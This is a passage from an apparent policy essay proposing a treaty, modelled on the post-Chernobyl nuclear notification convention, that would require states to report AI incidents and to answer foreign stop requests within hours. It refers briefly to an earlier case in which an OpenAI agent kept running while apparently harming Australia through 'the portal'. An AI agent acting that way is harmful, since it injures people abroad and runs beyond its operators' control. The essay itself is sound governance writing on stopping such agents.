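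Nuclear safety offers a model for the first step. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others at once if a radioactive release may cross its borders and affect them. That country must also tell them where and when the accident happened and what it knows about the cause. An AI version would have obliged the United States to tell Australia about the portal, but only once OpenAI had told the United States. Any such treaty would therefore have to start by requiring companies to report incidents to their governments.

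Notification would still leave the agent running. States could add a duty to answer a stop request within, say, two hours, either by having the company halt the activity or by giving reasons for refusing. The requesting state would have to show that the activity was causing harm on its territory and describe the activity in enough detail for the company to find it. A government could refuse a request that it thought was political, so a request would be much weaker than an order. Australia could have contacted a named official who had to reply, instead of relying on an email to a public inbox and a call several days later.
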